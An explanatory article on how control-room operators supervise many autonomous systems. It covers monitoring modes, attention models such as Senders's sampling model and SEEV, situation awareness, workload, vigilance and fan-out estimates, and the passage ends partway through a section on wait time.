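# How operators in control centres supervise many autonomous systems at once

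## What does a person supervising autonomous systems do?

Spacecraft, delivery drones, driverless taxis and some life-support plants run themselves most of the time, while a few people in control centres oversee them. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. The supervisor seldom steers anything and mostly divides attention among many streams, which are continuing sources of information such as video feeds or voice channels. The hard part is catching an anomaly, a departure from expected behaviour that may need a human response.

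At 2:49 a.m. on 14 January 2015, a red alarm on the front wall of NASA's mission control in Houston indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking into Node 2, a module of the International Space Station. The controller at the ETHOS console was responsible for the station's environmental and thermal systems, while colleagues looked after power, computers and other systems. The ETHOS controller told the flight director to expect the crew to begin their emergency response, and started checking whether the leak was real.

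NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the station's flight directors, recounts what happened next. Software on board shut off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The astronauts moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, closed the hatch behind them and sampled the air with a sensitive detector, which found no ammonia. In Houston, the team checked several other measurements for the changes that a real leak should have caused and found none. The controllers started a pump in one of the internal cooling loops, checked the readings again and concluded that no ammonia had escaped. An unusual computer problem had caused the alarm. The crew returned to the rest of the station nine hours after the alarm sounded.

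*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines supervisory control as a process in which a person interacts intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback from a task and sending commands to it. Between these interactions the computer continues on its own, as the station's software did when it closed the vents before anyone in Houston had given an order.

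Sheridan's *Automation* splits the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming together amount to setting goals. The ETHOS controller was monitoring until 2:49 and diagnosing afterwards. Starting the pump was a small intervention to get better information.

The mix of tasks varies a good deal between jobs. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes pilots who have no joystick and no live camera picture. Wing's drones plan their own routes and run their own health checks, so the pilots do very little planning or programming during a shift. They monitor deliveries, the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system, and when a drone sits badly on its charging pad, they send someone to move it.

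### Watching, stepping in and answering requests

People often describe all such work as keeping a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that this wording doesn't distinguish a person who receives information from a person whose instructions change what the machine does. They are writing about AI decision systems in general, but their objection also applies to control rooms, where the same vague phrase can cover three quite different arrangements.

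In continuous watching, the operator looks directly at the streams and has to notice whatever matters. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) gives the example of a remote monitor for automated vehicles, who observes the driving in real time and runs diagnostics but cannot take over. Because nothing prompts the operator to look at a particular vehicle, they must sustain their attention and choose which one to watch, leaving the others unwatched for a while.

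Under management by exception, the automation acts by itself and the operator steps in only when something is flagged or looks wrong. Cummings and colleagues describe two modes of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In semi-automatic mode, which is management by consent, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, which is management by exception, the operator has about fifteen seconds to veto the computer's decision. If the operator is distracted, management by consent delays the action, whereas management by exception lets it go ahead. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in the spring of 2003, and Cummings and colleagues attribute the system's friendly-fire incidents at least partly to the automatic mode. The radar was known to show false targets, and fifteen seconds was too short for operators to identify them.

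Wing's pilots also work largely by exception, with far less at stake in any one decision. Working this way frees an operator's attention between alerts, but each alert needs a lot of it at once, because the operator has to work out what has been going on. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted in the paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of manually run plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A chemical plant takes more effort to understand than a radar track, so the comparison with fifteen seconds is loose, but an operator summoned by an alert doesn't get that time to prepare.

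In the remaining arrangement, the machine sends a request for help. SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation, defines remote assistance as a distant person giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage (cited in Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*). *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) used input from experts to set out the steps of such an episode. When the operator helps by driving remotely, they check and confirm the notification, connect to the vehicle, assess the scene, drive past the difficulty, hand control back and keep watching until the connection ends.

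Operators who answer automated vehicles' requests for help have to switch between street scenes without having seen what led up to each one. Requests can also overlap. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 participants guide automated vehicles past road works with up to four requests open at once. Operators don't have to spot problems themselves, which is a relief, but a vehicle sends no request if its software fails to recognise a problem.

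Many jobs combine monitoring with intervention. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as a precondition of remote assistance and remote driving rather than a separate service. The pilots described in Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* watch airspace and weather but can also override a drone's route. For any control room, including robotaxi centres, where staffing varies widely, it is useful to ask who has to notice a problem and what the machine does if nobody responds.

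### Why mixed streams are hard to combine

A supervisor may have to follow several kinds of stream in one shift:

- telemetry, the numbers that a machine reports about itself
- video
- alarms
- written messages from software agents
- voice channels
- procedures, which the operator reads and steps through alongside everything else

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of people watching two robots through three cameras each. Six views are a lot to watch, but these were synchronised and showed the same sort of thing, so a viewer could apply much the same idea of "normal" to each robot and compare the two directly.

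Operators can't use that shortcut with mixed streams. The streams update at different rates, so a reading that seems to contradict the video may just be older. They also come in different formats, so someone has to work out how a pressure reading, a spoken "no ammonia here" and a red line of text on the wall bear on the same question, without a common scale. Some streams are less reliable than others, and in the ammonia case the most prominent one was wrong, so the operator has to decide how far to trust each stream before combining them.

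The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how severe this difficulty can be. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Cummings and colleagues note that nothing in the control room indicated the stuck valve, and no instrument measured the water level in the core. Operators inferred that level from a reading elsewhere in the system, which misled them. Hundreds of alarms went off within a short time, and the operators settled on wrong explanations and ignored data that did not fit.

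Some data streams mislead operators even when every sensor works. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the telemetry looks steady until the controller can no longer compensate. An agent's messages can also mislead, because the agent writes them itself and a fault may corrupt what it reports. Procedures cannot cover every situation, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators to provide intelligence.

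Software can help combine raw information from different sources by filtering and grouping it before display, which engineers call data fusion. Cummings and colleagues describe an early trial in which military personnel matched missiles to missions with a detailed display and with a simpler graphical one. They found the detailed display too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem fully.

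### Situation awareness and workload

An operator who combines the streams has situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the ammonia night, reading the alarm was perception, and recognising that the other measurements did not fit a leak was understanding. Meanwhile, the flight director was anticipating, and already had several possible courses in mind before the crew's air readings came back.

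Researchers cannot directly observe how well an operator understands a situation. Their best-tested method is the freeze probe, in which they stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next, and score the answers against those of experts who know the full situation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT, the leading freeze-probe technique, detected a difference predicted by theory in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended. However, freeze probes cannot be used while operators supervise a real spacecraft, and researchers disagree about whether the interruptions affect the awareness they are meant to measure. Asking questions while the task continues is not clearly better. SPAM, the main technique of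 that kind, detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and in six of 15 it harmed performance or raised workload.

Self-ratings are easy to collect, but most comparisons find no significant correlation between them and probe scores. Moens and colleagues report the explanation that people are rating their confidence and workload instead. That seems right, because an operator who has missed something has no reason to give themselves a lower rating.

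Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting the operator, but it measures perception at most. Four of the ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation. Zhou and colleagues add that gaze alone cannot show why someone looked, so their tool replays the session and prompts the person to explain. People can also look at something without taking it in. Bainbridge remarked that operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

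*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between scores on these tests and task performance. An earlier synthesis had reported a stronger association, but *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that the synthesis had inflated the link by selecting statistically significant results. A good score is therefore weak assurance that an operator will perform well.

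Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* lists several definitions, including one close to this. In 1988 Hart and Staveland defined workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a given level of performance. Their definition allows for two people performing equally well while one of them is near their limit. Their questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, combines an operator's ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance into a weighted average.

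On average, the index separates easy work from hard. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed 19 articles that used a standard multitasking test, and the easy versions averaged 25.3 and the hard ones 62.8. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either version.

Physical measures of workload give inconsistent results. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes one study in which pupil responses rose and fell with the index, and another in which pupils widened most at moderate difficulty and less when the task got harder. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, take such disagreements as a reason to doubt that workload is a single thing. The practical course for a control room is to compare an operator's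 results on different days, and to be wary of any workload limit meant to apply to everyone.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the operator's state of mind, each judgement about a possible anomaly ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator treats it as real | Operator does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly present | Hit | Miss |
| No anomaly | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The same table applies to an alarm system. In 2015 the station's software gave a false alarm about ammonia, and the controllers treated it as possibly real for some hours before reaching a correct rejection. A more sensitive detector produces more hits but also more false alarms. It makes sense to accept many false alarms when a miss could kill the crew and a false alarm takes up nine hours.

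When leaks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 real leaks and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, and a leak is present in one check out of 100,000. Over 100,000 checks, it will raise about one correct alarm and 100 false ones. If a second detector is just as accurate and errs independently, both will raise a false alarm together about once in a million checks, so when they both sound, there is roughly a 90% chance that the leak is real.

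That calculation is why the ETHOS controller looks for confirming signs. It applies only when the readings are independent, and two readings that pass through the same faulty computer count as one. The astronauts' own detector was valuable because it gave an independent reading.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection not chosen to suit a person. Broadly, the operator must monitor whether the automation is working, and take over or call for help when it is not.

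Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice, just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

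Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore do the monitoring, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarms failed. If a computer is used because it can make decisions faster and with more data than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

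The paper's argument is based on process plants and flight decks and supported by a handful of studies, and some parts apply better today than others. Wing pilots don't fly manually in their job, so they have no manual flying skill to lose. But the points about knowledge and monitoring still apply with little change.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise, either on the real process for part of each shift or on a simulator. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. NASA spends heavily to train its flight controllers for years, first on small simulators of a single system and then as a team facing invented failures. The emergencies they had prepared for included an ammonia leak.

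Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses, because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. During the Apollo programme, instructors once disabled the main spacecraft in a simulation, and the controllers began to think about using the lunar module as a lifeboat. They thought such a failure was too unlikely to need detailed procedures, but when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, they already had a rough idea of what to do.

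## How much can one person watch at once?

Training helps operators make sense of an anomaly once they have noticed it. But to notice it, they usually have to be looking at the right stream at about the right moment, and nobody can look at five streams at once. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American engineering psychologist John Senders tried to calculate how often a person must look at each stream, and therefore how many streams one person can watch.

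### Senders's sampling model

Paul Fitts and colleagues had recorded where pilots looked during instrument landings, and treated frequent glances at a dial as a sign of its importance. Senders wanted a formula for how often people look at a dial. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) recount in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* that his participants watched four or six dials with wandering pointers and pressed a button whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Senders drove each pointer with the sum of dozens of sine waves, so participants could not predict its movement. The highest frequency among these waves is the signal's bandwidth, W, measured in cycles per second (Hz). The higher the bandwidth, the more the pointer jumps about rather than drifts.

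Communications engineers have a theorem, named after Nyquist and Shannon, about how many snapshots it takes to reconstruct a signal. The answer is at least 2W a second, because with fewer the signal can swing up and back between two snapshots without leaving a trace. Senders proposed that an ideal observer would look at each dial 2W times a second. If each look lasts D seconds, the dial takes up this share of the observer's time:

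T = 2W × D

The shares for all the dials add up, and the observer can keep pace only while the total is no more than 1.

If an operator watches five streams, each with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz, the fastest swing in each stream takes ten seconds, and the operator must look at each one every five seconds. With one-second glances, each stream has a load of 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the five together have a load of 1. The operator has no time left to type a message, answer a colleague or even move their eyes between screens. A sixth stream would bring the load to 1.2.

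Glances of 0.8 seconds would leave time for the sixth stream, but an operator can't shorten glances at will. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reasoned that more precise readings require longer glances. In their formula, each halving of the permitted error adds the same amount of time to the glance.

Five identical streams are also unusually easy to schedule, since the operator can go round them in order. Senders recognised that streams with different bandwidths rarely fit into a regular cycle, so another version of the model has the observer choose the next dial at random, favouring the faster ones. For the five equal streams, the average time between looks at each stream is still five seconds, but after any glance at a stream, there is about an 11% chance that the next ten glances will all land elsewhere. An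 operator can therefore look often enough on average and still leave a stream unchecked for more than ten seconds.

### Where people depart from the model

Senders called the regular sampler an unrealistic model of a person, but it was surprisingly close to how participants behaved with four dials. They looked at each dial about 2.44W times a second, slightly more often than the theorem requires.

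The fit was much worse with six dials. Senders had only about five participants, so Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial task with modern eye-tracking equipment and 86 people, and got almost the same results. The rate of looking still rose linearly with bandwidth, but each extra hertz added only about 0.6 looks a second to the roughly 0.2 that every dial received regardless of bandwidth. The fastest dial, at 0.48 Hz, therefore got about half of the 0.96 looks a second it needed, while the slowest got more than three times what it needed.

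This may be because these people had too much to watch. The six dials together call for 2.4 looks a second, and at about half a second per look that is a load of 1.2, which is too much by the model's measure. They responded by spreading their looks too evenly. For a control room, this is more worrying than if they had dropped the slowest dial, because the streams most likely to go wrong fell furthest short of the attention they needed.

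A more basic objection is that few operators need to reconstruct a signal. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most are "check-reading", or checking only whether a value is within its limits. A check-reader can safely ignore a pointer for longer when it is far from the limit. Senders compared this to reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. A sensible adult looks up again sooner if the infant was near the edge, was heading for it, or is generally lively.

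The same reasoning works with numbers. In a worked example by Eisma and colleagues, the fastest dial reads 70 degrees and the limit is 100. The chance that the pointer is over the limit is only 3.6% a tenth of a second later, and it peaks after about half a second, which is one candidate for the best time to look back. The 86 participants behaved somewhat like the adult at the pool, in that they were more likely to look at a pointer that was close to its limit or moving fast.

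That finding is odd because it means people could tell a pointer was moving fast before they looked at it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, suspected that people used peripheral vision. They had 33 students watch six dials on a screen, and in half of the trials the students could see only a circle around the point where they were looking. Without peripheral vision, the students hardly favoured the faster dials. The extra looks per hertz fell from 0.47 to about 0.1, and the share of limit crossings they detected fell from 46.8% to 31.1%.

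Even with a full view, the students missed more than half of the crossings in a one-minute task that had their whole attention, though a keypress counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. Dials are an easy case, because people can notice a swinging pointer in their peripheral vision. They can barely notice a new line of text in a message list that way, and they can't see a reading in a closed window at all. Operators with mixed streams probably have to rely more on memory and habit to decide where to look. The students who had to do that did badly, but they had little practice, whereas Senders trained participants for 30 hours.

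### Predicting which panel gets neglected

Bandwidth cannot be the only thing that draws the eye. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who built on Senders's work, added three more influences in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA's software for simulating aircrew. The chance that the operator looks next at a given area is

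P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

where the capital letters describe the display and the small letters are weights for how strongly each influence acts on the operator.

Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. Gore and colleagues rate it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. A panel with no event on it has no salience.

Effort (EF) is the work of getting to the information, and it is the only term that makes looking less likely. The software divides the angle between the current panel and the next one by 90 degrees and caps the result at 1.

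Senders contributed expectancy (EX), which is how often the operator expects something to change in a given place, from 0 (never) to 1 (often). An altimeter reading that falls at a steady rate scores 0, because the pilot already knows what it will be.

Value (V) is the importance of the information, or how serious it would be to miss it. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the panel's relevance to that task and adds up the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

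In this example, an operator supervises drones from four panels and is looking at the map straight ahead. The numbers below are invented but use the same scales. All weights are 1, and salience is zero everywhere because no alert is showing.

| Panel | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, straight ahead | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Video, 18° to the left | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
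| Messages, 27° to the right | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Battery temperatures, 63° to the right | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.07 |

The scores can be negative, so they only rank the panels and aren't probabilities. The operator will neglect the battery panel because it seldom changes and sits far to one side, even though it is the second most valuable of the four. Moving it to within 9 degrees of the map would raise its score to 0.53, about level with the messages. If it started flashing in its current position, its salience rating of 4 would rank it first.

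Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, studied anaesthetists and describe a shorter version of the model that leaves out salience and effort. The remaining factors depend mainly on the operator's knowledge. In the drone example, the battery panel is 0.19 behind the messages on the shorter version and 0.59 behind on the full one, so about two thirds of the full model's gap comes from the screen's position, which is easy to fix. The rest comes from low expectancy, which is harder to fix because an operator who almost never sees a panel change has correctly learned that looking there is usually a waste of time. The habit becomes complacency when the operator checks automation less often than its real risk of failure warrants.

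SEEV predicts pilots' attention well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with where pilots looked in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747, and found a correlation of 0.85. An extended version predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed critical changes, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions, although in a less realistic simulator. A correlation that high means the model put the conditions in nearly the right order and proportion, but the predicted times themselves could still be wrong. Someone also has to choose the model's inputs, and for a new control room, with no record of where operators look, those choices are partly guesswork.

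### Listening while looking

Both models concern the eyes, but many operators also listen to voice loops, which are audio channels that many controllers can hear and some may speak on. Moving a stream of information from the screen to the ears helps. The usual explanation is Wickens's multiple resource theory, which Strayer and Drews (2007) summarise in *Attention*. It holds that a person has several partly separate pools of mental capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. The pools a task draws on depend on the sense it uses (sight or hearing), the kind of material (verbal or spatial), the stage of the work (perceiving and thinking, or responding) and the form of the response (voice or hand).

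An operator who watches a map while listening to a colleague combines a visual, spatial task with an auditory, verbal one, so the theory predicts little interference. Watching two videos is much worse, partly because the eyes can point at only one of them at a time. Reading a procedure while listening to a voice loop falls in between, because the two streams use different senses but both consist of words.

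Listening can still interfere with a visual task, even though the two use different senses. Strayer and Drews note that people drive worse when they talk on the phone, although the conversation needs neither their eyes nor their hands. One explanation is a bottleneck between perception and action, where the brain decides what to do. When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, the second response is late. Senders and colleagues cite early experiments in which the delay was as much as 150 milliseconds. That delay is trivial in a control room, but the experiments tested simple reactions. If the bottleneck also applies to working out what a strange reading means, the response to the second signal could be delayed much longer.

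Astronomers ran into this problem two centuries ago. They timed a star's passage by watching it cross a line in the telescope while listening to a ticking clock, and each observer made a consistent error that differed from the others'. Bessel suggested in 1822 that people cannot compare a sight and a sound in the same instant, and that some take longer than others to switch between them.

Senders and colleagues concluded from the research of their day that adding another sense did not much increase the total amount of information a person could process, but did make them less likely to miss a signal during a long watch. So a control room that moves a stream to audio should expect its operators to miss fewer signals, which is an argument for alerts by sound or touch, but it shouldn't count on them handling many more streams.

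Not all psychologists accept multiple resource theory. David Navon compared resources to the stone in stone soup, which adds nothing to the dish, and proposed that tasks interfere because processing one corrupts the processing of the other. Similar tasks clash on either account, so the disagreement matters less to someone arranging a control room. But the theory is better at predicting which pairs of streams will clash than how badly they will.

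### Looking without noticing

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a short film of two basketball teams and count the passes made by the players in white. Halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game, beat their chest and walked off. Strayer and Drews report that 58% of the viewers did not see the gorilla.

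Those viewers were doing what the experimenters had asked, and ignoring everything else helped them do it, so they weren't being careless. A controller comparing two pressure readings is in much the same position. Telling the controller to pay more attention would not obviously help, because they are already concentrating on the readings.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, even a fairly conspicuous one. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 cockpit simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of these events when they were the first surprise of the experiment, and 29% of later ones, when they had reason to suspect more surprises were coming.

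Nearly all the improvement was in events outside the window, where misses fell from 50% to 23%. For events on the instrument panel, the rate was 41% both times. The 50% figure may be too high, because many of those studies gave pilots an absorbing three-dimensional display that drew their eyes down into the cockpit. The researchers also had to combine quite different experiments to get usable numbers. Still, the main comparison is a reason for caution about control-room trials in which operators know that faults are coming, because a real anomaly is more often like the first surprise.

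An attractive display can make people miss other things. Head-up displays project flight data onto the pilot's view ahead, so the pilot can read it without looking down. In the pooled studies, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27% for pilots without one. The difference is hard to explain by where the pilots were looking, because those with the display already had their eyes pointed in the right direction.

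### Narrowing under load

When one task becomes demanding, people tend to concentrate on it and neglect the others. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 had a problem with the landing gear while approaching Miami. They put the aircraft on autopilot and worked on the problem together. Somebody accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend at about 200 feet a minute. The crew did not respond to an altitude alert in time, and about a hundred people died in the crash.

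Eye tracking can measure this narrowing. The simplest measure is dwell time, the percentage of time that a person's gaze spends on each area. It shows how they share out their looking, but nothing about the order. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, used two further measures. Stationary gaze entropy describes how widely a person's gaze is spread:

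H = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the share of looks that each area receives. It is zero for somebody who looks at one area only, and for three areas it reaches about 1.58 if they all get equal shares. Gaze transition entropy applies the same idea to the moves between areas, and is low when someone's next move is easy to predict from where they are looking now.

The data came from 40 students, one of whom the researchers excluded. The students kept a moving target inside a square with a joystick, watched four gauges with the help of a warning system that was right 70% of the time, and retuned a radio when a spoken message told them to. When the target became harder to control, they looked at fewer places (stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58) and in a more fixed pattern (transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19). According to an earlier analysis of the same data, they also gave the gauges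 less attention.

More frequent radio messages had the opposite effect. Students who received 16 messages in 20 minutes moved their gaze less predictably than those who received four, with a transition entropy of 0.22 against 0.19. Cui and colleagues think the students were checking the radio panel in anticipation of messages. Extra work therefore does not always narrow an operator's attention. The effect seems to depend on whether the work holds the gaze in one place or keeps drawing it away. Entropy is also hard to use as a warning sign, because a low figure could mean either tunnel vision or a sensible decision to concentrate on the hardest task.

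Recording the brain's electrical activity can show how it responds once an alarm appears, which gaze data cannot. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) made such recordings with 120 people in two experiments, reported in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*. Ten shapes, standing in for an alarm display, appeared for a tenth of a second around the edge of the view, and participants had to find the odd one out and report which way its opening faced. A brain response between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the shapes appeared marked the shift of attention towards the target. A longer response followed, lasting until about half a second after the shapes appeared, as the person continued to process the target.

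The early brain response correlated with how fast people responded to the alarm and with their general ability to search for symbols, while the longer one correlated with how demanding they found the work. In the second experiment, a main task came first, and its difficulty changed how the longer response related to the ratings of demand. Noticing an alarm and dealing with it therefore appear to be partly separate processes, and an operator might notice an alarm but be too busy to deal with it. However, watching flashing shapes is very different from working in a control room, and these correlations cannot show which brain response a better alarm should strengthen.

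### Keeping watch for hours

All these failures can happen in the first minute, but others take time to develop. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied radar operators and found that they detected fewer signals the longer they watched. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's warning that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour belongs to the same line of research.

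Researchers have confirmed many times that people become less vigilant the longer they watch, but they disagree about why. According to the depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. According to the underload theory, the task is so dull that arousal falls and attention wanders. A more recent proposal is that people keep weighing the benefit of continuing to watch against the benefit of doing something else, and shift their effort accordingly.

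If depletion is to blame, operators need rest and fewer streams, but if the cause is underload, they may need more to do, and taking streams away could make things worse. Under both theories, performance should fall over time, so a decline alone doesn't show which is right. Experimenters try to separate them by changing the pace of signals, because a rapid series should deplete operators and a slow one should bore them.

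*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments in which 123 people tracked a target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals but not others, for about 12 minutes. Performance declined, but the decline began at different times on different measures, especially when the signals came quickly. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and the weighing of costs all play a part. They may well be right, but because their conclusion fits every theory, it gives a control-room manager little help in choosing between a rest and an extra task. The sessions were also much shorter than a control-room shift.

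A study at MIT tested operators for much longer, in a simulated mission lasting several hours. Christin Hart (not the Hart behind the NASA Task Load Index) worked on it with Cummings and described it in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010). Operators supervised a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did most of the work, and Hart deliberately left the operators with little to do.

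The operators were bored and spent most of their time distracted. Their attention to the mission fell from hour to hour. Compared with operators in an earlier study with a moderate workload, they did better in some respects and worse in others. Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily reduce performance.

Operators tended to keep themselves busy for about the same share of the time however much work the mission required, and that share was well above what was necessary. The extra activity was associated with better results in finding and destroying targets, but it interfered with the automation's tracking of them. Operators who gave the mission more attention did better, particularly at tracking. The best performers either concentrated intensely or managed their boredom by switching their attention back and forth. Experience with video games was associated with worse results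 in destroying hostile targets.

So bored operators reliably became distracted, but this did not always lead to failure. This may be because the mission kept producing new targets, and an operator whose attention had drifted could often catch up. Distraction might do more harm if a single serious fault occurred in an otherwise quiet shift. Hart mentions the Northwest Airlines crew who lost track of where they were in 2009 and flew 150 miles past their destination.

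Air traffic controllers can have too little work or too much, sometimes both on the same shift. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) review 34 studies and report that controllers disengage when they have too little to do and process what they see less well when they have too much. Traffic difficulty, time at the position, time of day and the passivity that automation encourages affect vigilance in combination. This partly explains why laboratory studies, which usually vary one or two factors at a time, have not settled what causes vigilance to decline.

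A lapse in vigilance is also hard to investigate afterwards, because the logs record what happened to the aircraft but not where the controller's attention was in the seconds before. Researchers would like to detect lapses as they happen. Of the 34 studies, 20 recorded brain activity and 17 tracked the eyes. Most had between 10 and 30 participants, and about a third used students or trainees instead of professional controllers. Aich and colleagues judge that these tools are far from ready for an operations room. Existing systems cannot reliably distinguish an underloaded controller from an overloaded one, and a supervisor needs to know which it is before giving that controller more or less traffic. In one of the simulator studies, with 12 participants, software that classified workload from brain activity was right 75% of the time during calibration.

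## How many autonomous systems can one person supervise?

To tell whether an operator has too much to do, a manager needs some idea of how much one person can handle. Senders's calculation gives a limit for someone who has to look at every stream. But many operators leave a system alone until it needs attention, and engineers estimate their limit from how often that happens and how long the operator spends on it each time.

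### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long an operator needs to deal with one system once they turn to it. Besides the time spent typing a command, IT in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) includes the time it takes to understand the robot's situation and decide what to tell it.

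Suppose a drone flies well by itself for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Once the operator has helped it, they have 180 seconds before it needs them again, which is enough to help nine other drones for 20 seconds each. With the first drone, that makes ten. This is the fan-out (FO), the estimated number of systems that one operator can supervise:

FO = NT / IT + 1

For the drones, that is 180 / 20 + 1 = 10.

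The formula describes an ideal case in which identical drones do independent jobs and need help one at a time, and the operator switches between them instantly. Each drone takes up 20 of every 200 seconds, so ten drones leave the operator no time to rest, which is a load of 1 in Senders's terms.

Real operators need some idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Engineers call the percentage of time an operator is busy "utilisation". A 70% limit would reduce the ten drones to seven.

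The inputs are also less reliable than they seem. Neglect time ends when performance falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. A company that can tolerate late parcels will get a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, from the same drones. Interaction time is hard to measure because, as Crandall and Cummings point out, a researcher would have to know what the operator is thinking about. They add that shorter interactions are not always more efficient. An operator who gives a robot hasty instructions may have to deal with it again soon afterwards.

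Interaction time also depends heavily on the interface. In the road-works experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants who drew a vehicle's path with the mouse needed at least ten inputs to get it through at the standard zoom, while those who picked from suggested paths needed only three. Participants rated the workload of picking a path at 6.1 on a 20-point scale, against 9.7 for drawing one. So a company can sometimes raise its fan-out without changing the vehicles.

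### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell objected that the basic formula leaves out wait time (WT), which is how long a system that needs help goes without it, because the operator is busy or has not noticed. They split it into the two causes:

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

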